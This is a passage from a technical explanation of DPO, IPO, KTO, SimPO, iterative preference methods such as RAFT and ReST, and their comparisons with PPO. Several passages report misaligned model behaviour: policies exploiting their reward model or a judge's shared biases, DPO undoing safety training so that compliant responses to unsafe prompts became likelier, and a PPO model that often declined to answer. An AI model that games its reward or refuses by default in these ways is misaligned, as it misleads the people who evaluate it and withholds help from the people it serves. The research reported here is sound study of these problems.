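Like standard RLHF, DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Neither method requires pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of the DPO loss for full rankings.

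DPO also assumes that the optimal policy is realisable (the network can represent it) and that training reaches it. The derivation finds the best of all possible distributions over responses, but a real policy is one network with limited capacity, and developers usually stop training early. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that early stopping and similar constraints weaken DPO's link with RLHF, because the derivation doesn't account for them.

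The third assumption is coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that the claimed equivalence usually relies on the implicit reward being right for every possible response. Supervised training can at best make the reward accurate on average for responses like those in the data. RLHF's reward model has the same weakness, but RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to favour responses the reference policy would rarely produce. DPO restrains the policy only on the responses in its dataset, and Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which this lets the policy drift arbitrarily far from the reference policy.

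For β to work as intended, labels must also sometimes disagree. In the worked example, labellers choose B over A 27% of the time, and those labels stop the gap between A and B from growing beyond 1. Many public datasets have only one label for each pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of the time and no finite gap is large enough to minimise the loss. Hu and colleagues show that in this situation the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Such a policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. In practice, DPO policies stay near their reference policies because of limits on training, such as early stopping, rather than because of the loss.

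### IPO, KTO and SimPO

Researchers have proposed many variants of the loss. Three of the best known change different parts of it.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) addresses the runaway gap. Azar and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, argued that a separately trained reward model also acts as a restraint, and that DPO loses this restraint by removing it, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry model and directly maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty. The resulting loss is a squared error:

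loss = (log(π(preferred) / ref(preferred)) − log(π(other) / ref(other)) − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1 the target is 5, so training raises the odds of the preferred response over the other by a factor of about 150 and penalises any further increase. The drawback is that every pair has the same target, which, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, strengthens the signal from nearly tied pairs and weakens it for pairs with a clear winner. IPO also controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes, so both can move far from their starting points.

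**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only single responses marked good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than preference pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the loss on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point, the policy's current KL divergence from the reference policy. Gains and losses far from this point count for progressively less, and developers can weight good and bad examples differently. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and matched it with up to 90% fewer good examples. Hu and colleagues caution that KTO's training ignores how some terms in its loss depend on the policy, which could in principle prevent it from converging.

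**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) removes the reference policy. DPO's implicit reward measures how much likelier a response has become, so the response with the higher reward can be the less likely one. If training takes one response from 1% to 5% and another from 60% to 70%, the first has the higher implicit reward, but the policy will usually write the second. SimPO instead uses β times the average log probability per token, which is closer to what guides generation and does not penalise a response merely for being long. It also requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a set margin (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025)). Dropping the reference policy saves memory compared with the usual way of running DPO, although *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges that DPO could match this if developers computed the reference probabilities separately. Hu and colleagues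 argue that nothing in SimPO's loss limits how far the policy moves, so developers must stop training before it converges.

Lambert considers the choice between such losses far less important than the starting model and the data.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Surprisingly, DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios, and that gap can grow while both probabilities fall. If the preferred response drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the loss falls, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that no labeller compared.

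Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even when they trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

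In their explanation, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each token has its own list. A token is more likely to be chosen when its list matches the hidden state more closely. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction given by the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token. As a simplified example, place "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a line. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the positive direction, where "Yes" lies furthest along.

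For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden states matters too. Razin and colleagues turned this into a score for each preference pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). It is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They tested it by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, barely predicted these changes.

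The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, then trained each with DPO to prefer refusals. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Training then lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, and compliant responses became more likely. The models had written these responses themselves, so training on a model's own fresh responses does not by itself prevent the problem. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly rewards the preferred response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising refusal rates further.

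Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary instruction training, where DPO has worked well. A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be correct. In the worked example, labellers usually prefer B to C, but the optimal policy reduces B's probability from 30% to 17% because A is better than both.

Song and colleagues go further and argue that the fall can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data. Suppose a network represents B as lying exactly halfway between A and C, and starts by giving each a probability of one third. The data contain only A and B, and labellers tend to prefer B. If the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and β is 1, a policy that learns the gap between A and B will extend the trend to C. Its final probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. B has become less likely despite being preferred, and the best response,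 which nobody labelled, has doubled its share. (The rewards printed in the paper's own version of this example make A the best response, apparently by a slip, but the argument does not depend on them.)

The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers. The preference pairs covered 50 of the responses and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method with a reward model lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common, so preferences among some of them gave no information about the rest. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but this time regardless of their quality.

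The two papers describe much the same process with opposite results. In both, training learns a direction from the worse response to the better one, and responses further along that direction become more probable. In Song and colleagues' example these are higher-quality responses, but when "No" is preferred to "Never", the response further along is "Yes". Which case applies depends on how the network represents the responses, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Pairs whose responses clearly differ in the quality that matters are safer, because the direction learned from them is more likely to lead to better responses.

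### Explicit preference optimisation and the defence of offline training

Hu and colleagues argue that DPO, IPO and most related losses cannot improve a policy where it is poor without damaging it where it is already good. Suppose people prefer A to B two times out of three, and the reference policy already gives A two thirds of the time and B one third. The DPO loss depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so this match does not lower it. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when the odds of A over B have doubled from 2 to 4, so that the policy gives A 80% of the time. As β shrinks, the policy approaches always giving A.

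Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy is for. Hu and colleagues want a policy whose probabilities match people's preferences. Under the RLHF objective, which favours high reward, 80% is correct. Their criticism therefore applies to RLHF's goal as much as to DPO. It is strongest for tasks such as story writing, where varied answers are valuable, and weakest for questions with one right answer.

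Their alternative, explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), does not use an implicit reward. One version calculates a predicted preference from the policy's probabilities, as π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)), and trains it towards a weighted average of people's preferences and the reference policy's own prediction. If those two already agree, the average is the same and the policy does not change. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about as many comparisons as DPO (14.64% against 14.62%). After a correction for answer length, EXPO led with 20.3%, against 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO.

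The same paper gives three reasons to use offline training despite the growing evidence for online methods. First, most of that evidence comes from comparisons with DPO or older losses, so a better offline loss might close the gap. The paper compares EXPO only with other offline methods, so this remains a conjecture. Second, many researchers who favour online training still recommend using DPO or a similar loss on fresh responses. This is a good argument for the loss, but relying on it means accepting the case against fixed data. Third, and most convincingly, offline training is much simpler, which matters for prototypes and for teams with little computing power, even if the resulting policy is somewhat worse.

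## Iterative methods that relabel the model's own outputs

Iterative methods keep the offline loss that makes DPO simple but give up the fixed dataset. They train in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A labeller scores or compares the responses.
3. A selection rule keeps the good responses, or pairs a good response with a bad one.
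4. The policy trains offline on the selection, and the next round starts from the new policy.

The methods differ mainly in their selection rule. Filtering methods train only on good responses, while pairwise methods also make bad responses less likely.

### One round with four responses

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them 3, 2, 1 and −2. Three common selection rules treat them as follows:

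| Score | Keep the best | Keep all above 1.5 | Pair best with worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Make likelier | Make likelier | Make likelier |
| 2 | Ignore | Make likelier | Ignore |
| 1 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| −2 | Ignore | Ignore | Make less likely |

Both filtering methods train on the responses they keep, using the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π(response). They discard the worst response, so it has no effect on the policy, however bad it is.

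The DPO loss uses the worst response, but it depends only on the order of the two scores. A pair scored 3 and 2.9 would count as much as this pair, scored 3 and −2. Picking the best and worst responses makes the label more reliable, because labellers seldom disagree when the gap is wide. However, the reward model may overrate the top-scoring response, and the more responses the policy generates, the more likely it is that at least one is overrated.

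Training on more of the responses to each prompt may not help much. In mathematics, where a program marks each answer correct or incorrect, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and got about the same results as with one random pair per prompt. Training skipped roughly half of their problems because the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, so no pair was possible.

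### Filtering: RAFT and ReST

Filtering works because the best of several responses is usually better than a typical one, and the policy can learn to write such responses at the first attempt. If a policy answers a prompt well 25% of the time, at least one of four responses will be good 68% of the time. A policy that imitated the selected responses perfectly would then answer well 68% of the time, and the best of four responses in the next round would be good 99% of the time. Reaching 99% in a single round would take 16 responses per prompt. In general, two rounds of choosing the best of K with perfect imitation are equivalent to one round of choosing the best of K², although imitation is imperfect in real fine-tuning.

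RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) takes 2,048 prompts per round, samples K responses to each and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. With K at 32, a round generates 65,536 responses and trains on 2,048 of them. The KL divergence between best-of-K and ordinary sampling is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which limits how far each round can move the policy. This bound is 0.6 for four responses and 2.5 for 32.

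The RAFT paper tests the method on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Before PPO or RAFT training, the fine-tuned model had an average reward of 0.77 on held-out prompts. PPO raised this to 2.08 and RAFT to 2.29. Out of 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's response on 66 and PPO's on 14. When PPO's KL penalty was halved, RAFT's lead shrank to 44 against 32, so PPO's settings made a large difference.

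PPO was also at a disadvantage because the researchers trained it with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, whereas RAFT updated the whole model. They did this because PPO needed four models in memory at once, which was too much for their eight graphics processors. RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time, because sampling, scoring and training are separate stages. It took 5 to 7 hours, depending on K, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7. The memory saving helps a small laboratory, but the reward and human ratings don't show which update is better when memory is plentiful.

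Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reduced sampling further by reusing each batch of responses several times. In a "Grow" step, the policy generates a large dataset of responses. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the policy on the responses that score above a reward threshold. The threshold rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training set becomes smaller and its quality improves. The original human-written examples stay in the training mixture to keep the policy from drifting too far.

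They tested ReST on translation, where good automatic scores already existed. The reward scores for German to English, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Training | Samples generated | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 16 million | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 16 million | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 32 million | 83.1 |
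| PPO | 24 million | 71.6 |

The supervised model was trained only on human translations. Training on the policy's own translations without filtering them added just 1 point, so most of the gain came from filtering. PPO barely improved on supervised training, which suggests a poor run. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's held steady.

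ReST's threshold is the same for every prompt, but a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores aren't necessarily comparable between prompts. If its scores for one prompt are all high, the filter keeps even the poor responses, and if they are all low, it keeps none. RAFT avoids the problem by ranking responses only against others to the same prompt.

### Pairwise methods: iterative DPO and its relatives

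Iterative DPO usually pairs the best and worst of K responses. In its main experiment, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* instead paired a response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. Pairing rules are meant to select two responses that differ enough for the label to be informative but are still close to what the policy would write.

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is designed to sample from the optimal policy in DPO's derivation, the reference policy reweighted by e^(reward/β). Training has not yet produced that policy, so RSO samples responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability e^((score − highest possible score)/β). It then labels pairs of accepted responses and runs DPO on them.

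If 3 is the highest possible score and β is 1, RSO always accepts the response that scored 3 and accepts the others 37%, 14% and 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, a more usual value, it accepts the response that scored 2 only about once in 22,000 tries. In practice developers limit the number of samples, so the accepted responses may be a poor approximation of what the best policy would produce.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* therefore proposes multi-step RSO, which starts with a large β and lowers it in stages, training a policy at each stage. If a typical response scores 1 point below the best and the final β is 0.1, using eleven stages raises the acceptance rate at each stage to about 40%.

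The same paper compared these methods with equal numbers of labels. A 13-billion-parameter reward model played the part of human labellers and supplied about 77,000 labels for each method. Offline DPO trained on all 77,000 pairs. Both versions of RSO used the pairs to train a reward model of their own, which then labelled new responses. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 pairs and spent the other 52,000 labels on new responses over three rounds. The 13-billion-parameter model then scored the results:

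| Method | Labeller for new responses | Reward, familiar prompts | Reward, prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | – | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | learned reward model | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | learned reward model | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | simulated people | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Running RSO in multiple steps raised its reward by 0.34 on familiar prompts. This brought it within 0.08 of iterative DPO, even though its new labels came from a learned reward model. The gap between the two methods was larger when GPT-4 compared each with offline DPO on 100 familiar prompts. Iterative DPO won 42 and lost 13, while multi-step RSO won 37 and lost 24. The experiments were run in 2023 on 3-billion-parameter models. They also used a simulated labeller, which is more consistent than people, so the results probably overstate the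 performance of the method that relied on it most.

Iterative reasoning preference optimisation, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts iterative DPO to problems with known answers. In each training pair, the preferred response reaches the right answer through a chain of reasoning, and the rejected response reaches a wrong one. The method also adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred response, because plain DPO often makes that response less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same term in 2025 and saw no benefit. The preferred responses in their runs had not become much less likely, so the term had little to correct.

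### Choosing a labeller

Many iterative methods simplify RLHF's policy update but still need a reward model. RAFT, ReST and RSO all use reward scores to select responses, and iterative DPO usually begins by training a reward model on the original preference pairs. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* classes RAFT, RSO and PPO with a fixed reward model as offline methods because none of them collects new human feedback during training, even though they all sample new responses.

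Any labeller has to remain reliable as the policy's responses change. How likely this is depends on the labeller.

A **fixed reward model** is the usual choice because it is fast and cheap to run. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on a varied collection of open datasets, because groups with small budgets usually can't afford fresh human feedback in every round. This assumes that preferences learned from other models' responses also apply to the new policy's responses. Length bias is a known weakness. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, responses grew longer during training because the ready-made reward model gave long answers higher scores. They partly compensated by using a length-adjusted reward to choose the final model.

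Optimising one labeller's score can also damage skills that the score doesn't measure well. After online DPO on chat prompts with this reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

A **language model acting as judge**, as in the online AI feedback of Guo and colleagues, needs no preference data, and developers can change what it rewards by rewriting its instructions. This method assumes that the judge's preferences match people's, even on responses that the policy has learned to write because the judge favours them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* points out that a policy trained this way converges to the labeller's preferences, whether or not they are the right ones. Evaluation can hide this problem because a similar model often judges the final results, so learning a bias that both judges share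 looks like an improvement.

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy writes several responses and is then prompted to grade them. This removes the need for a separate reward model, and the policy's grading may improve as it trains. But no outside signal corrects the grades, so if the policy becomes biased toward confident mistakes, it will both produce them and grade them highly.

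A simpler form of self-labelling relies on agreement between answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023), a 540-billion-parameter model answered each question many times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, although the training used no answers known to be correct. The method assumes that the most common answer is usually right. If the model makes the same mistake on a question most of the time, training reinforces that mistake.

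An **automatic checker** is the labeller least affected by changes in the policy, because a correct answer stays correct however the policy phrases it. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) used a version of ReST on mathematics and programming problems and reports large gains, but notes that the method needs a reward function, ideally an automatic one, and a fair number of problems for every new task. Checkers can also pass correct answers that the policy guessed without useful reasoning, so Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training data. They also removed proofs, because comparing final answers can't verify a proof.

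**People** set the standard that the other labellers imitate, and they can notice new faults absent from the training data. But they are slow and expensive, and they find it harder to choose between responses as the responses improve, which happened in Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds.

### When later rounds stop helping

In 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model that labelled ReST's outputs generalised worse as the policy moved away from the one that generated the original data. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to supervised training, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. The reward score kept rising with a second Grow step, while human ratings were best after one. The researchers suggested retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human labels for the latest responses, much as Bai and colleagues had done.

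In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a bad labeller directly. A reward model based on Mistral-7B stood in for true human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers then flipped some of the labels at random. Offline DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these pairs. Iterative DPO first trained a reward model on the same pairs and then ran three rounds with that model as the labeller. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won against the fine-tuned model it started from, as judged by the true preferences:

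| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO needed all three rounds to overtake offline DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, its final lead was only about 1 point. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO made the policy much worse than its starting point after one round, and the policy declined further in each of the next two. Offline DPO barely improved the policy at that noise level but didn't make it worse.

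Zhang and colleagues explain that iterative DPO treats the reward model's labels as certain, however unreliable they are. Random label flips in a fixed dataset partly cancel out because they push the policy in no particular direction, but a reward model trained on those flips repeats the same errors in every pair it labels.

Flipping 45% of labels is an extreme test. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, so each would have been wrong about 16% of the time if all their disagreements came from independent mistakes. The experiment is better evidence about reward models scoring unfamiliar responses, where their accuracy could fall close to chance without anyone noticing.

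### Fixed or updated reference policy

In an iterative method, developers can keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy throughout or replace it with the latest policy at the start of each round. This choice determines the objective that training optimizes.

Take the earlier example in which the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1. With perfect training, the first round produces the optimal policy, which gives A 78% of the time. If the reference stays fixed, later rounds have the same target, and new data only help the policy to reach it more accurately. If the reference is reset, each round applies the reward again:

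| Probability of A | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Updated reference | 50% | 78% | 92% | 97% |

Three rounds with an updated reference have the same target as one round with β divided by three. With enough rounds, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* therefore keeps the starting policy as its reference, and notes that resetting the reference resembles older reinforcement learning methods that maximise reward with no KL penalty. RAFT has a similar tendency, since each round imitates the best responses of the latest policy. Dong and colleagues offer an optional KL penalty, which lowers a response's score before ranking if the policy has become much more likely to write it.

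*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* tested the argument in 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. REBEL, the online version of reward distillation, resets its reference each round. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% after one round to 43.8% after three, then fell to 42.9% after five. A corrected version, which subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds have already built into the policy, improved in every round, from 39.0% to 44.1%. DPO with a fixed reference improved from 39.8% to 45.4% over three rounds.

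This pattern fits the theory, but REBEL's decline is less than a point, and Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of at least 1 point on the same benchmark. REBEL's β also rose from almost zero to 0.01 over the first three rounds, so the runs don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

Updating the reference can also help. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it along with the sampling policy in mathematics but kept it fixed for chat. When they kept it fixed in mathematics, training was more likely to collapse into very short responses, and the policy solved fewer problems. Early in training, the model's shorter answers had been right more often, which may have taught it to be brief even when that made its answers worse. It is unclear why updating the reference helps prevent this. The theory suggests that updating the reference is less risky with a checker than with a reward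 model. In both cases the policy loses variety as the reward compounds, but a reward model's mistakes compound as well.

### The case for training in rounds

Proponents of iterative methods argue that training can get most of the benefit of fresh samples without sampling after every update. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online runs did about as well as fully online ones, and both clearly beat offline DPO. If refreshing the samples a few times is enough, the rest of the process can be ordinary offline training with a supervised loss.

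Iterative training is simpler to engineer because the policy's weights don't change while it generates a round of responses. Many machines can therefore generate the round in parallel, using software built for fast generation. Developers can also look through the selected responses before training on them, and may spot a policy that has begun to exploit its reward model. In RLHF, the policy has usually trained on such responses before anyone sees them.

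The same responses can also train several models. Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train GPT-Neo, an older 2.7-billion-parameter model, on its own responses, which raised its average reward from −1.23 to 0.21. Training it on a LLaMA model's selected responses instead raised the reward to 0.74. The stronger model's responses were evidently more useful here than fresh samples from the policy itself, though GPT-Neo had not had supervised fine-tuning and so could benefit more from imitation.

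Training can be unstable even with a supervised loss. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and had to change the optimiser's settings to reduce this. For chat, training was too unstable to use when they sampled only once every 100 updates. Iterative training also takes longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, three rounds took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

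The policy itself also limits these methods, since selection can reinforce only what the policy already writes at least occasionally. *Beyond Human Data* compares how often a model solves a problem on the first attempt with how often it solves it at least once in many attempts. Training raised the first-attempt rate substantially, but the paper acknowledges that this rate may not reach the many-attempt rate. If none of a policy's responses to a problem is right, there is no correct answer for a filter to keep or for a checker to put in a pair.

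## Results when the methods are run on the same tasks

Few studies have run all three methods on the same tasks. The fullest comparison is still *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, in which Xu and colleagues trained models with DPO, iterative DPO and PPO for dialogue, safety and programming. PPO did best in most of these tests, and iterative DPO usually beat offline DPO. Later studies compare fewer methods at a time, and DPO does best in several of them.

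### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They scored the models' responses with a public reward model they had not used in training. The fine-tuned starting model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718.

GPT-4 and human judges then compared answers to 100 prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

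| Comparison | GPT-4: PPO wins | GPT-4: PPO losses | People: PPO wins | People: PPO losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | 42 | 30 | 45 | 29 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36 | 28 | 38 | 33 |

These leads are small for so few prompts. If PPO and DPO were equally good, one of them would still lead by 12 or more in 72 decided comparisons about 20% of the time. A lead of 8 or more in 64 between equally good methods would occur nearly 40% of the time. The reward scores rank the methods in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible, but PPO's advantage over iterative DPO in dialogue could easily be close to zero.

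The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Models released with the dataset scored the results. In the table, a helpfulness score of zero means that a model is as helpful as Beaver, a chat model the dataset's creators also released.

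| Method | Fine-tuning beforehand | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | General instructions | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Also SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | Also SafeRLHF's safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Also SafeRLHF's safe responses | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Also SafeRLHF's safe responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
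| PPO | General instructions | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Also SafeRLHF's safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The gap between DPO (55.4%) and iterative DPO (99.9%) overstates the benefit of the iterative rounds, because the iterative runs started from a better-matched model. From that model, offline DPO reached 71.8% and the first iterative round reached 86.7%. The iterative run used new responses and also took its labels from a reward model, so either or both could explain the remaining difference. Offline DPO reached 95.8% when trained without the pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

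The difference in helpfulness is harder to explain away. Iterative DPO made the model almost perfectly safe but left it less helpful than Beaver, while PPO improved both qualities. A model can get a high safety rate by refusing to answer, so the rate alone is not impressive. When Xu and colleagues trained with PPO on the filtered pairs, the reward model learned only about safety, the policy often declined to answer, and helpfulness fell to −8.04.

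### Programming

The programming results show the widest gaps. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and, after screening with public tests, could submit ten of them to hidden tests. The model solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, compared with 15.2% after fine-tuning alone, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 0% after offline DPO. For offline DPO, the model was trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass through them it wrote many meaningless snippets.

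PPO's advantage on APPS, another programming benchmark, depended on model size. These are the shares of introductory problems solved within five attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

These experiments are weaker evidence about RLHF than they appear. PPO's reward came from running the programs against tests, whereas RLHF usually uses a learned reward model, which can be wrong. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can work well when the reward is accurate.

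Iterative DPO also had little fresh data. On APPS, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and for many problems none of them passed. For those problems, the preferred program came from the dataset instead of the model. In PPO training, the model went through the problems 16 times and wrote new programs as it learned. Lanchantin and colleagues later got good results in mathematics using the DPO loss with much more frequent sampling, so the loss may not be why iterative DPO failed here.

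### How tuning changed PPO's rank

A less careful version of PPO would have lost some of these comparisons. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used batches of 64 responses, and made three changes in turn:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate an update.
- Larger batches, of 512 responses by default, make each update less noisy.
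- A moving reference policy slowly follows the policy in training, so the KL penalty does not tie the policy to its starting point for the whole run.

Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The CodeContests column gives the share of problems solved by at least one of 1,000 programs, so its figures differ from those based on ten submissions.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
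|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory APPS problems with the same model, 16 percentage points more than basic PPO and 10 fewer than tuned PPO. In dialogue, even basic PPO scored higher than iterative DPO's 0.678, so tuning hardly affected the comparison.

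The researchers also tuned DPO somewhat, trying several batch sizes and reporting the best. Changing β made little difference. But they trained PPO on the dialogue data for five passes and DPO for two. The moving reference also let PPO get further from the starting model than a fixed reference would, which may explain part of its lead over offline DPO.

### Separating the data from the algorithm

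In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model, in most of their experiments. To compare algorithms, they used the same preference pairs to train the model with DPO and to train the reward model for PPO.

PPO outscored DPO by an average of only 0.7 points across the benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Results for Llama 3, a newer model, are inconclusive because DPO is ahead in the paper's commentary but PPO is ahead in its results table.

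The choice of data had a larger effect. Across the 14 preference datasets tested, good data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. A larger reward model improved mathematics scores by up to 5 points but had little effect elsewhere. Extra unlabelled prompts contributed least, although the ability to use them is supposed to be one of RLHF's advantages. They helped mainly when they matched the skill being tested.

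Data affects the results so much that PPO's average lead of 0.7 points could easily reverse if a comparison gave DPO slightly better data than PPO.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use newer models but have not settled the ranking. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in a single software framework, so that differences in code could not affect the results. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. They trained on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with preference pairs built from their own answers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems:

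| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| Best GRPO variant | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

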